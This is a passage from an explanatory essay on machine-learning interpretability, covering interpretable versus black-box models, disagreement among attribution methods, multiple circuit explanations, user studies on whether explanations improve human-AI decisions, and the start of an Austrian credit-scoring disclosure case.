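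A simple model has practical advantages too. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about a person. If people enter each one wrongly 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. Rudin also suspects that many judges don't know that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which they could see at once in a short list of rules.

*No silver bullet* objects that nobody has rigorously defined an interpretable model, and that such models need explaining too. Suppose the lender uses a decision tree that asks about debt, then income and then, if needed, repayment history. Applicant 000's path through the tree is "high debt, no steady income, refused". Anyone can read the tree, but the path isn't a sufficient reason, because it includes the applicant's high debt, which isn't needed to guarantee the refusal.

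### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

There would be little reason to use a black box for an important decision if simple models were always as accurate. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. Three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The researchers found faults in the data because they could interpret the results, and correcting those faults led to significant improvements.

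According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), most users of machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model. Rudin also criticises a chart published by DARPA, a US defence research agency, that showed accuracy falling as models became easier to explain. The chart had no scale and was not based on any data.

COMPAS is only one complicated tool, and it may have done no better than three rules because nobody can predict rearrest very well from the available information. Other tasks may reward complexity. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that simple models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Räz adds that a less accurate model is also less true, since it captures less of the world. Still, Räz cites a 2021 comparison in which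 interpretable models did about as well as black boxes on tabular data, and concludes that people should prefer interpretable models if such results are right.

As of 2026, whether interpretable models can perform as well as complicated networks still depends on the type of data. For tables, the results that Rudin and Räz cite support interpretable models, but those results are too old to cover the newest methods. For images, text and molecules, complicated networks clearly perform better. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) mentions AlphaFold2, which predicts the structures of proteins, a task that had been unsolved for half a century, and describes networks that identify one type of tumour accurately enough for clinical use. Nobody has built a chatbot that is comparable to those of 2026 and whose whole computation a person can follow.

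Rudin expects that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but that is a weaker goal than building a model people can follow completely. The choices are therefore hardest in areas such as medical imaging, where the stakes are high and results on tabular data are little help.

### When a simplification misleads

Boge and Mosig's discussion of scurvy shows how a simplification can be harmless at first and misleading later. In 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons, which prevented the disease. For more than a century, the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes, all of which left less vitamin C. "Citrus juice prevents scurvy" was true enough while sailors had fresh lemons, but it misled people once they changed the amount of vitamin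 C, which the explanation left out.

The same can happen with a loan. Suppose the application form also asks for a work email address, which the network never receives, and that so far the applicants with one have been exactly those with a steady income. "Refused for lack of a work email" then predicts the lender's decisions as well as "refused for lack of a steady income". The two explanations predict different decisions only for an applicant who has a work email or a steady income but not both.

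Boge and Mosig argue that a scientific explanation should make testable predictions, and that a good test is one on which rival explanations disagree. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains new evidence E, given background knowledge B:

[P(H | E, B) − P(H | not E, B)] / [P(H | E, B) + P(H | not E, B)].

The measure ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that H is irrelevant to E. Suppose we consider the income and email hypotheses equally likely, and submit an application with low debt and a steady income but no work email. Say that approval has a probability of 0.95 under the income hypothesis and 0.05 under the email hypothesis. An approval would raise the probability of the income hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.95, and a refusal would lower it to 0.05. The measure is then (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9.

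For an ordinary application, both hypotheses make the same prediction, so the measure is 0. An explanation could therefore pass Zerilli's test on thousands of ordinary applications and still cite the wrong factor.

In one of Boge and Mosig's cases, researchers trained a network to recognise images of tumorous tissue and mapped the pixels that mattered most. The highlighted regions seemed to be cancerous, but the network might have been responding to something else, such as brightness. The researchers stained the tissue with dyes that reveal tumours, and the results were consistent with the maps. The staining could have shown that the regions weren't cancerous, so it did test that idea. But if tumours also happen to be brighter, the network might still be responding to brightness. Ruling that out would require images in which the brighter regions aren't the tumorous ones.

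Maps of another network's output highlighted mucus-rich regions when it identified a type of tumour, which fits what biologists know about that tumour. Boge and Mosig do not count this agreement as a test, because researchers had used the same knowledge to interpret the maps. An explanation that fits existing beliefs may be what evolutionary biologists call a "just so story".

Schuster and Boge propose a check that does not require a new experiment on the tissue. A method should give similar explanations for similar inputs or models, and different explanations for different ones. The maps for the husky and the flute fail the second requirement, as do maps that stay the same after someone randomises the network's weights. Passing the check does not prove that an explanation is correct, since a method can be consistently wrong.

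How much a simplification matters also depends on how someone uses it. "No steady income" works well for predicting that the lender will refuse other applicants without one, but it is poor advice for applicant 000, who would need to change more than that. The email explanation works just as well for prediction, but a regulator who relied on it would investigate an input the network doesn't have.

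### What evidence would change minds

Experiments can do least to change the position of Erasmus and colleagues, because it concerns what the word "explanation" means. Even a network that chose its outputs partly at random would fit their statistical model. Evidence could still affect how much their position matters. If people given accurate interpretations did no better at any task than people given false ones, it would matter little in practice that a true explanation exists.

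Páez's view is easier to test because he defines understanding by what people can do. Researchers could give one group a simplified model of a network and another group a partial but true account of its mechanism, then ask both to predict what the network would do in unfamiliar cases. If the second group did clearly better, "true enough" would seem too low a standard.

To challenge Zerilli, someone would have to find decisions that reviewers approved from a brief, predictive explanation but would have rejected if they had known how the model worked. The race example shows that such cases are possible. An audit could estimate how common these cases are by comparing decisions made from brief explanations with decisions made with full access to the same models. A very low rate would support Zerilli.

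Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes application that required a black box. A single application would count against this claim if skilled teams had seriously tried to build an interpretable model for it and still fallen well short of the black box. Medical imaging is an obvious place to look. But if an interpretable model read mammograms as well as the best networks, hospitals would find it hard to justify using anything else.

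## Whether one output has one right explanation

Accepting only explanations that are true of the computation would rule out the work email as the reason for refusing applicant 000, but several true explanations would remain. Even a single method can give more than one, depending on the reference applicant. Measured against applicant 111, the missing income accounts for 2/3 of the refusal, and debt and history account for 1/6 each. Measured against applicant 110, only income and debt change, because repayment history is the same in both applications. Changing income first gives 010 and changing debt first gives 100, and the lender refuses both. Each change brings about the refusal in one of the two orders, so income and debt get 1/2 each and history gets nothing.

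| Reference | S | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| applicant 111 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| applicant 110 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| applicant 101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| average of all eight applicants | 5/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The last row adds up to only 3/8 because the lender refuses 5/8 of these applicants anyway. All four rows are correct, but a lender who used the second would tell the applicant that repayment history made no difference, and a lender who used the third would say the same about debt. The network's eleven numbers provide no basis for choosing one reference over another.

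### A second network with the same decisions

Mechanisms can be ambiguous too, at least for someone who sees only the decisions. Consider another network for the same lender:

g = max(0, L + H) − max(0, L + H − 1)

output = max(0, S + g − 1)

The lender approves the loan if the output is at least 1. If the applicant has high debt and a blemished history, g = 0 − 0 = 0. If only one of the two is in the applicant's favour, g = 1 − 0 = 1, and if both are, g = 2 − 1 = 1. So g is 1 when the applicant has low debt or a clean history, and the output is 1 only if the applicant also has a steady income. This network approves 101, 110 and 111 and refuses the other five inputs, as the first network does.

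The first network checks for two favourable pairs of answers, while the second combines debt and history before it uses income. Neither the table of decisions nor any explanation based only on it can show which network the lender uses.

Someone who can look inside the networks can tell them apart with one experiment. In the first network, copying h1 from the run of applicant 110 into the run of 000 turns the refusal into an approval. In the second, copying g between the same two runs changes nothing, because S is still 0. So there is a definite answer here to how the network reached its refusal, even though it can't be determined from the decisions alone.

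### How often attribution methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models. Of these, 22 usually applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they compared which inputs ranked highest, the order of those inputs, and whether each counted for or against the output.

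The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs, the similarity of the rankings depended on the size of the regions being ranked. LIME and SHAP ranked large regions very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the rankings of individual pixels from two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001.

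A second group of 25 people had to choose between conflicting explanations. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. A match with intuition makes an explanation plausible but is weak evidence that it is faithful. The paper also reports that 12 of the 14 people who said they had met such conflicts at work (86 per cent) either resolved them by personal rules of thumb or did not know how to.

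One response is to train models for which different explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods agree. This produces a different model, so it doesn't help explain the original one. The methods can also agree and all be wrong.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used one explanation method, SHAP, to compare pairs of models that made the same predictions. In 35.4 per cent of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the two models' SHAP rankings of the inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings differed much more between models of different kinds, such as decision trees and linear formulas, than between models of the same kind.

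SHAP can give different attributions for two models that agree on every case in a dataset, even though it depends only on how outputs vary with inputs. The models can differ on the altered cases that SHAP gives them, and they can reach the same decisions from different scores. Between applicants 111 and 000, income accounts for half of the fall in the first loan network's score and two-thirds of the fall in the second's, which is only from 1 to 0. Each attribution is right about its own network, and an applicant needs only the one for the network that the lender used.

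The format of the data also matters. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the classifier fixed and sorted one numerical input into bins. In 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the conditions, the SHAP values changed substantially but the predicted class did not. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, which gives the data scientists some reason to ignore the exact numbers.

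### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The theorem that SHAP and similar methods may do no better than guessing can sound like a proof that there is no right explanation. What Bilodeau and colleagues proved is narrower, and it has two conditions:

- *The input can vary.* It must be able to take a range of values around its actual one, and the reference must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
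- *The class of models is rich.* It must include models that behave in any given way near the actual input and follow simple bent lines further away.

Under these conditions, any attribution can occur with any model behaviour near the actual input. Income can therefore have the same attribution in two models even though a small rise in income would raise one model's output and lower the other's. A user who sees only the attribution cannot tell which of the two models they have.

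The theorem doesn't apply to the loan network because each of its inputs has only two values. Even where the theorem does apply, there is a fact about which way the output would move, but the attribution doesn't contain it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs on changed inputs would be enough to check whether a model is sensitive to ten pixels of a watermark, if the model's output doesn't change too steeply. The check would never wrongly report that a model is sensitive, and it would detect a sensitive model more than 90 per cent of the time.

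*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. Suppose a lender trains two networks on past applications in which everyone with a steady income also had a work email address. One network might learn to use income and the other to use the email address. A stable ranking would put the same input first for both networks, so it would be wrong about one of them. Ranking the two inputs as equal would avoid this error, but the ranking would no longer be complete.

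Applicant 000 doesn't need stability, because the question is about the network that refused the loan, but stability matters more to a scientist who wants to know which input really predicts repayment.

### Thousands of circuits in one small network

Even when the network and the question are fixed, researchers can find many mechanisms that pass their tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for all such mechanisms in networks small enough to search thoroughly. It calls two explanations *incompatible* if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

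Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes "exactly one of A and B is true". One algorithm for this checks that A or B is true and that they are not both true. Another checks for "A without B" and "B without A". The researchers searched in two ways:

1. *Find the circuit first.* They deleted parts of the network and kept every remaining circuit that still gave the right outputs. They then looked for ways to read its units as logical steps such as "A and B". They found 85 circuits, with about 536 readings each on average.
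2. *Choose the algorithm first.* They took two candidate algorithms and looked for units whose activations matched the algorithms' variables when they intervened on both. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation in the first search. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but networks could still have more than one. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

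So many explanations turn up partly because the test for a circuit is lenient. A circuit passes if it still works when everything else is removed, even if the deleted parts affected the original output. In the first loan network, either h1 or h2 alone is enough to approve applicant 111, so each would pass as a circuit for that approval, though both contributed to the score of 2. But the second search did intervene on the network and still found rival algorithms.

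### Matching any algorithm to any network

Causal abstraction requires an *alignment map*, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. For the loan network, the map matched P with h1 and Q with h2. For larger networks, researchers usually allow only linear maps, which form variables from weighted sums of neurons, but the definition also permits nonlinear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, under these further conditions:

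- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Each layer has activations that would lead to any desired output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can carry out the algorithm itself. The researchers showed this with language models that had to complete sentences, such as one in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. With a complicated enough map, an algorithm for this task matched the models perfectly even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. The researchers tested the match on examples they had not used to fit the map, so memorisation does not explain it.

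Despite this result, the earlier test still shows that the first loan network does not compute "low debt or a clean history". That network's hidden layer does not distinguish applicant 010 from applicant 100, so no map, however complicated, can recover the difference.

### Different questions about the same refusal

Many conflicts between explanations disappear once the question each one answers is stated in full. For applicant 000, the gradient and SHAP give different answers, and both are right. The gradient is zero for all three inputs because a very slight change leaves both hidden units at 0. SHAP compares this applicant with applicant 111 and attributes 2/3 of the difference in their outputs to income.

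Yao defends this kind of *pluralism*, the view that there are several legitimate types of explanation and that none can replace the others. Each type has its own standard of success. An explanation of a network's internal parts should help someone change those parts, while an explanation of its general behaviour should help someone predict that behaviour.

Pluralism also explains how attributions that use different references can all be right, provided that each explanation states its reference. "Compared with applicant 110, income and debt count equally" does not contradict any other row of the table. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct without saying what each assumes. In their checklist, researchers report such choices, including the reference and what it means for an input to be absent.

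Some disagreement between explanations is noise. In the experiment on binning, LIME's explanations were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP's across repeated runs. The question was the same each time, so the differences can't be defended as right answers to different questions. Taking more samples may reduce this noise.

Pluralism doesn't resolve the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found either, because they deliberately kept the goal and the way of simplifying the same. Two explanations that differ on which unit carries out a logical step are therefore different answers to the same question.

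### Choosing the better explanation

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose that interpretability researchers use similar standards. They call these standards *explanatory virtues* and regard them as signs that an explanation is true. Besides accuracy, they include:

- *Simplicity*: the explanation has few parts or a short description.
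- *Unification*: it connects several observations instead of treating each separately.
- *Fruitfulness*: it predicts observations that nobody used in constructing it.
- *Being hard to vary*: no small edit would improve log(accuracy) − complexity.

These virtues can rule out explanations with parts that explain nothing or a special exception for each awkward case. The explanation "h1 detects a steady income together with low debt" is better on grounds of unification than a separate explanation for each of the eight applicants, because it helps explain all eight decisions.

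Simplicity is less reliable as a guide to mechanisms. The rule "a steady income, and low debt or a clean history" is shorter than "a steady income and low debt, or a steady income and a clean history". But the shorter rule describes the second loan network, so choosing it for the first would be a mistake. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can avoid this mistake because they require explanations to refer to real parts of the network before comparing their virtues. They also concede that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues doubt that researchers should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node, and in their experiments, selecting for simplicity did not narrow the explanations to one.

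### Stricter tests

A dispute about real networks shows what better tests can do. The networks take two rearrangements of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. One team concluded that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Another concluded that each neuron helps rule out a set of possible answers.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both teams had noticed real properties of the neurons but not worked out how the neurons combine. They proposed a third explanation that accounts for both properties, and tested it with a *compact proof*. A program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, calculates how far the real network could differ from it, and derives a minimum accuracy guaranteed for the real network. If the explanation is good, running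 the program should take less time than trying every input.

The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, and computing the guarantee was about three times faster than trying every input. The explanation based on ruling out answers gave no useful guarantee for any network. The new explanation also failed for roughly half of the networks, and inspection showed that many of these worked differently. Interventions had been less informative, because the results still pointed in the same direction when Wu and colleagues repeated the second team's interventions on a network that could not work as that team proposed.

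A compact proof can strongly support an explanation, but a failed proof is weaker evidence against one, because the researchers may have turned a good explanation into a poor calculation. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody yet knows how to use compact proofs to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

Another way to rule out competing explanations is to require linear maps, which excludes matches that depend on a complicated map. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. But with this requirement, researchers may miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for every part of the network and to show that any omitted part makes no difference. That would rule out many of the circuits that pass only because the test does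 not account for the parts it deletes.

Some rival explanations may pass every test. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. They also consider the pragmatic reply that having several explanations is harmless as long as each is useful for prediction or control. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict the lender's decisions, since the rules for the two loan networks agree on every applicant. But an engineer who wants to modify the network has to know which of the two it is. Setting h1 to zero in the first network would change only the decision about applicant 110, whereas setting g to zero in the second would make the lender refuse everyone.

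## What explanations do for the people who use a model

An engineer who wants to modify a network needs to know its mechanism, but most people who work with a model only have to decide what to do with its output. An explanation that helps them should improve their decisions, and researchers can test this by showing it to some people and withholding it from others. Few researchers run such tests. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7 per cent) included any evaluation with people.

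### What to measure

The experiments mostly use four measures:

- *Predicting the output*: participants see an input and guess what the model will do with it.
- *Catching errors*: researchers include cases where the model is wrong and check whether participants overrule it.
- *Joint accuracy*: researchers count how often the participant's final decision is right. Ideally, the person and the model together do better than either would alone.
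- *Stated trust*: participants rate how much they trust the model.

Trust is easy to measure but says little about whether an explanation helped. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no recommendations and is right in a share a of cases. If people follow its right recommendations at rate r and its wrong ones at rate w, their joint accuracy is

a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w).

A helpful explanation makes people follow the model more often when it is right or less often when it is wrong, while a merely persuasive one makes them follow it more often in both cases. If both rates rise by d, people's accuracy changes by (2a − 1)·d, where a is the model's accuracy. With a model that is right 87 per cent of the time, following it 10 percentage points more often adds 7.4 points of accuracy, even though people have become no better at spotting its mistakes. With a model that is right half the time, their accuracy doesn't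 change, and with a worse model it falls. People might report more trust in all three cases. More trust is therefore a good sign only if people trust right outputs more and wrong outputs less.

### Showing people the whole model

People predict a model's output more accurately when the model is simple. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what various models would output for an input, both before and after a small change to it. Participants' accuracy fell as the number of operations in the model rose, even though researchers usually consider all these models interpretable.

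*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) also studied whether people follow a model when they should and catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its formula. The two-fact formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

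The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-fact formula were much better than the other groups at predicting the model's outputs, by about 0.9 standard deviations judging from the reported test statistics. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the outputs of the eight-fact model. On ordinary apartments, people would on average have done better by accepting the model's price.

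The last two apartments had one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model overpriced both because it didn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Participants who could see a formula corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than those who couldn't, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations.

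The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's price. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again made smaller corrections if they weren't warned, but the formula made no significant difference among those who were.

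The participants were members of the public working with one simple model, so estate agents might have done better. But the results give reason to doubt that inherently interpretable models, like those Rudin recommends, make their errors obvious to users.

### Reasons for a single recommendation

Many earlier studies found that explanations improve people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1 per cent alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0 per cent. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have improved their score.

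Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, which for reviews consisted of highlighted words and for the law questions was a short written argument. The results for beer reviews were typical:

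| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| people alone | 82% |
| the AI alone | 84% |
| people who saw the AI's answer and confidence | 89% |
| people who also saw the words behind the answer | 88% |

People and AI together were more accurate than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy in any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the recommended answer made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, it made them about 5 per cent more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see these mistakes for themselves.

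Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a human expert worked no better than those from LIME, though people liked them. On the law questions, 63 per cent of participants who saw one type of expert explanation found the AI's help useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only its confidence.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the review data and offer a reason for the lack of improvement. They prove that an explanation computed from an input and an output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can only help people use information they would otherwise have missed, and in the review tasks they had missed little. For example, the explanation "no steady income" adds no information about applicant 000 to what the loan officer already has in the application. It might still prompt the officer to look again at pay slips the network never received.

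A meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, cited by Guo and colleagues, also found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

### Explanations that carry no information

The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues showed in 1978 that people may accept an empty reason, such as "because I have to make copies" from someone asking to use a photocopier. Researchers call such reasons *placebic*, after placebo. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises the finding as people noticing when a reason is missing but, for a small favour, perhaps not examining the one they get.

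The study of fake hotel reviews included a test of this kind, in which some participants saw randomly highlighted words. Guo and colleagues calculated how much each type of explanation improved accuracy, with 95 per cent confidence intervals:

| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| words highlighted by LIME | 0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| similar reviews | 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| words highlighted at random | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |

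Random highlights gave more than two-thirds of the benefit of real ones, and the intervals overlap. The AI in this study was right 87 per cent of the time, so random highlights could have produced a 7-point gain just by leading people to follow the AI about 9.5 points more often. Without this control group, researchers could easily attribute the whole gain to the explanation's content.

Meaningless explanations can make it harder for users to judge how well a system performs, as happened in a study of 60 people described in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025).

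### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write fluent reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o predict whether people earned more than a certain amount and whether students passed a course. GPT-4o was right in about 67 to 76 per cent of cases. The 320 participants saw its prediction either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

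The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, accounting for less than 1 per cent of the variation. It did affect how often people followed the AI, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation, and the increase applied to both right and wrong predictions. The more persuasive explanations also seemed to slow people down and make them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

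Two other experiments had fairly similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but did not significantly change the rate at which they overruled wrong advice, which went from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent. People benefited overall, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. In a much smaller experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw the AI's answer before its explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8 per cent before the explanation and 48.8 per cent after it, but they became more confident.

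Links to sources seem to help more. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with 16 people who used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and the participants accepted 9 of these wrong answers. They then repeated the tasks after seeing examples of follow-up prompts. Across both parts of the study, participants gave the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources.

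A larger controlled experiment varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with sources. Explanations made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. A source helps people judge whether the answer is right, which is what they needed to know in this task, but it does not explain why the model gave that answer.

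### Trust in an imagined court ruling

Explanations can make people accept a decision that goes against them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with the help of AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, gives the results on seven-point scales:

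| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling of being treated with respect. That is a real benefit, but the results do not distinguish right rulings from wrong ones. An explanation that discourages someone from appealing a wrong ruling harms that person. People who had actually lost a case might also react differently. *AI and justice* (2026), the Nuffield Foundation's review of AI in UK justice, found no study of the effects on individuals in real AI-assisted cases.

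Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. The type of explanation also matters. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Contrastive explanations increased people's trust, but full explanations lowered it below that of people who got no explanation, perhaps because the full explanations were too long. The system in that experiment was trustworthy, so the increase in trust was warranted.

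### Finding a fault in a model

Developers have more time than someone deciding a single case, and they can deliberately look for a model's weaknesses. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this with their own model of apartment prices. They could see from its formula that it added $350,000 for every extra bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment. They found one such apartment in their data and invented another, and the model overpriced both. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. However, seeing the formula made participants in their study slightly worse at correcting the model's error.

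Attributions have also exposed faults, as when LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on message headers. There is less evidence on whether explanations of a network's mechanism help expose faults. Guo and colleagues trained two text classifiers, one on data that included toxic comments, and tested whether a language model, standing in for a human auditor, could identify which one that was. Seeing a classifier's one or two most important internal features made no reliable difference to the auditor's accuracy, while seeing five raised it by about 4 percentage points. Three features already contained nearly all the relevant information, so the auditor was not making full use of them. Human auditors might do better or worse.

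### Tested reliability instead of explanation

If explanations rarely help users catch errors, perhaps users should rely on evidence that the model works. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories about mechanisms have often been wrong, but a careful trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why. London argues that people should judge medical AI the same way, by testing how accurate it is for a particular use.

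Bansal and colleagues' results offer some support, since people got the whole benefit of the AI from its answer and its confidence. Testing also avoids a danger that *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) describes, in which people trust a language model because of its facile explanations and stop asking for better ones.

The main objection is that a test can miss failures that occur only under conditions it doesn't cover. The apartment model accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in prices, and it helped people with ordinary apartments. For the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people who used the model made worse estimates than people who had no model. The formula revealed this failure, which a test on typical apartments would have missed.

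Someone who relies on testing can answer that people should use a model only in conditions like those of the test. People then need a way to recognise cases outside those conditions. The warning about unusual apartments pointed out such cases without explaining the model's output, but the researchers in that experiment already knew which apartments were unusual.

### Evidence for and against each option

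Sun distinguishes between two ways to stop people from relying too much on AI, which are helping them understand the system and getting them to weigh the evidence themselves. In 2023, Miller proposed a version of the second approach called *evaluative AI*. The program gives evidence for and against each option the person is considering, rather than recommending one and defending it. For applicant 101, it might list the steady income and clean history in favour of a loan and the high debt against it, and leave the decision to the loan officer.

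Bansal and colleagues had tested something similar, except that their AI still made a recommendation. Some participants saw evidence for both the AI's answer and the next most likely one. When the AI's confidence was low, they agreed with it less often than people who saw evidence only for its answer, but their final decisions were no more accurate overall. Doubting a wrong answer doesn't lead to a correct decision unless the person also finds the right answer.

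In 2024 Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested the proposal with an AI that gave no recommendation. Its users made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who received a recommendation, but they were also slightly more likely to reject correct help. That drawback becomes more serious as models improve, because someone who overrules a model that is nearly always right needs information the model lacks.

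## What is owed to a person whom a decision affects

The people in those experiments could accept or overrule a model's output, whereas Applicant 000 can only ask for reasons and object. The law in the European Union and the United States entitles such an applicant to some kind of answer, but the rules differ on what it must contain.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. CK went to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The firm argued that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more, but it lost in court in 2019.

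It had given CK only a score and a statement that certain social and demographic data had equal weight in the score. The score suggested that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

CK then tried to enforce the 2019 decision, and a Vienna court asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The court asked the EU's highest court whether the law requires this much disclosure.

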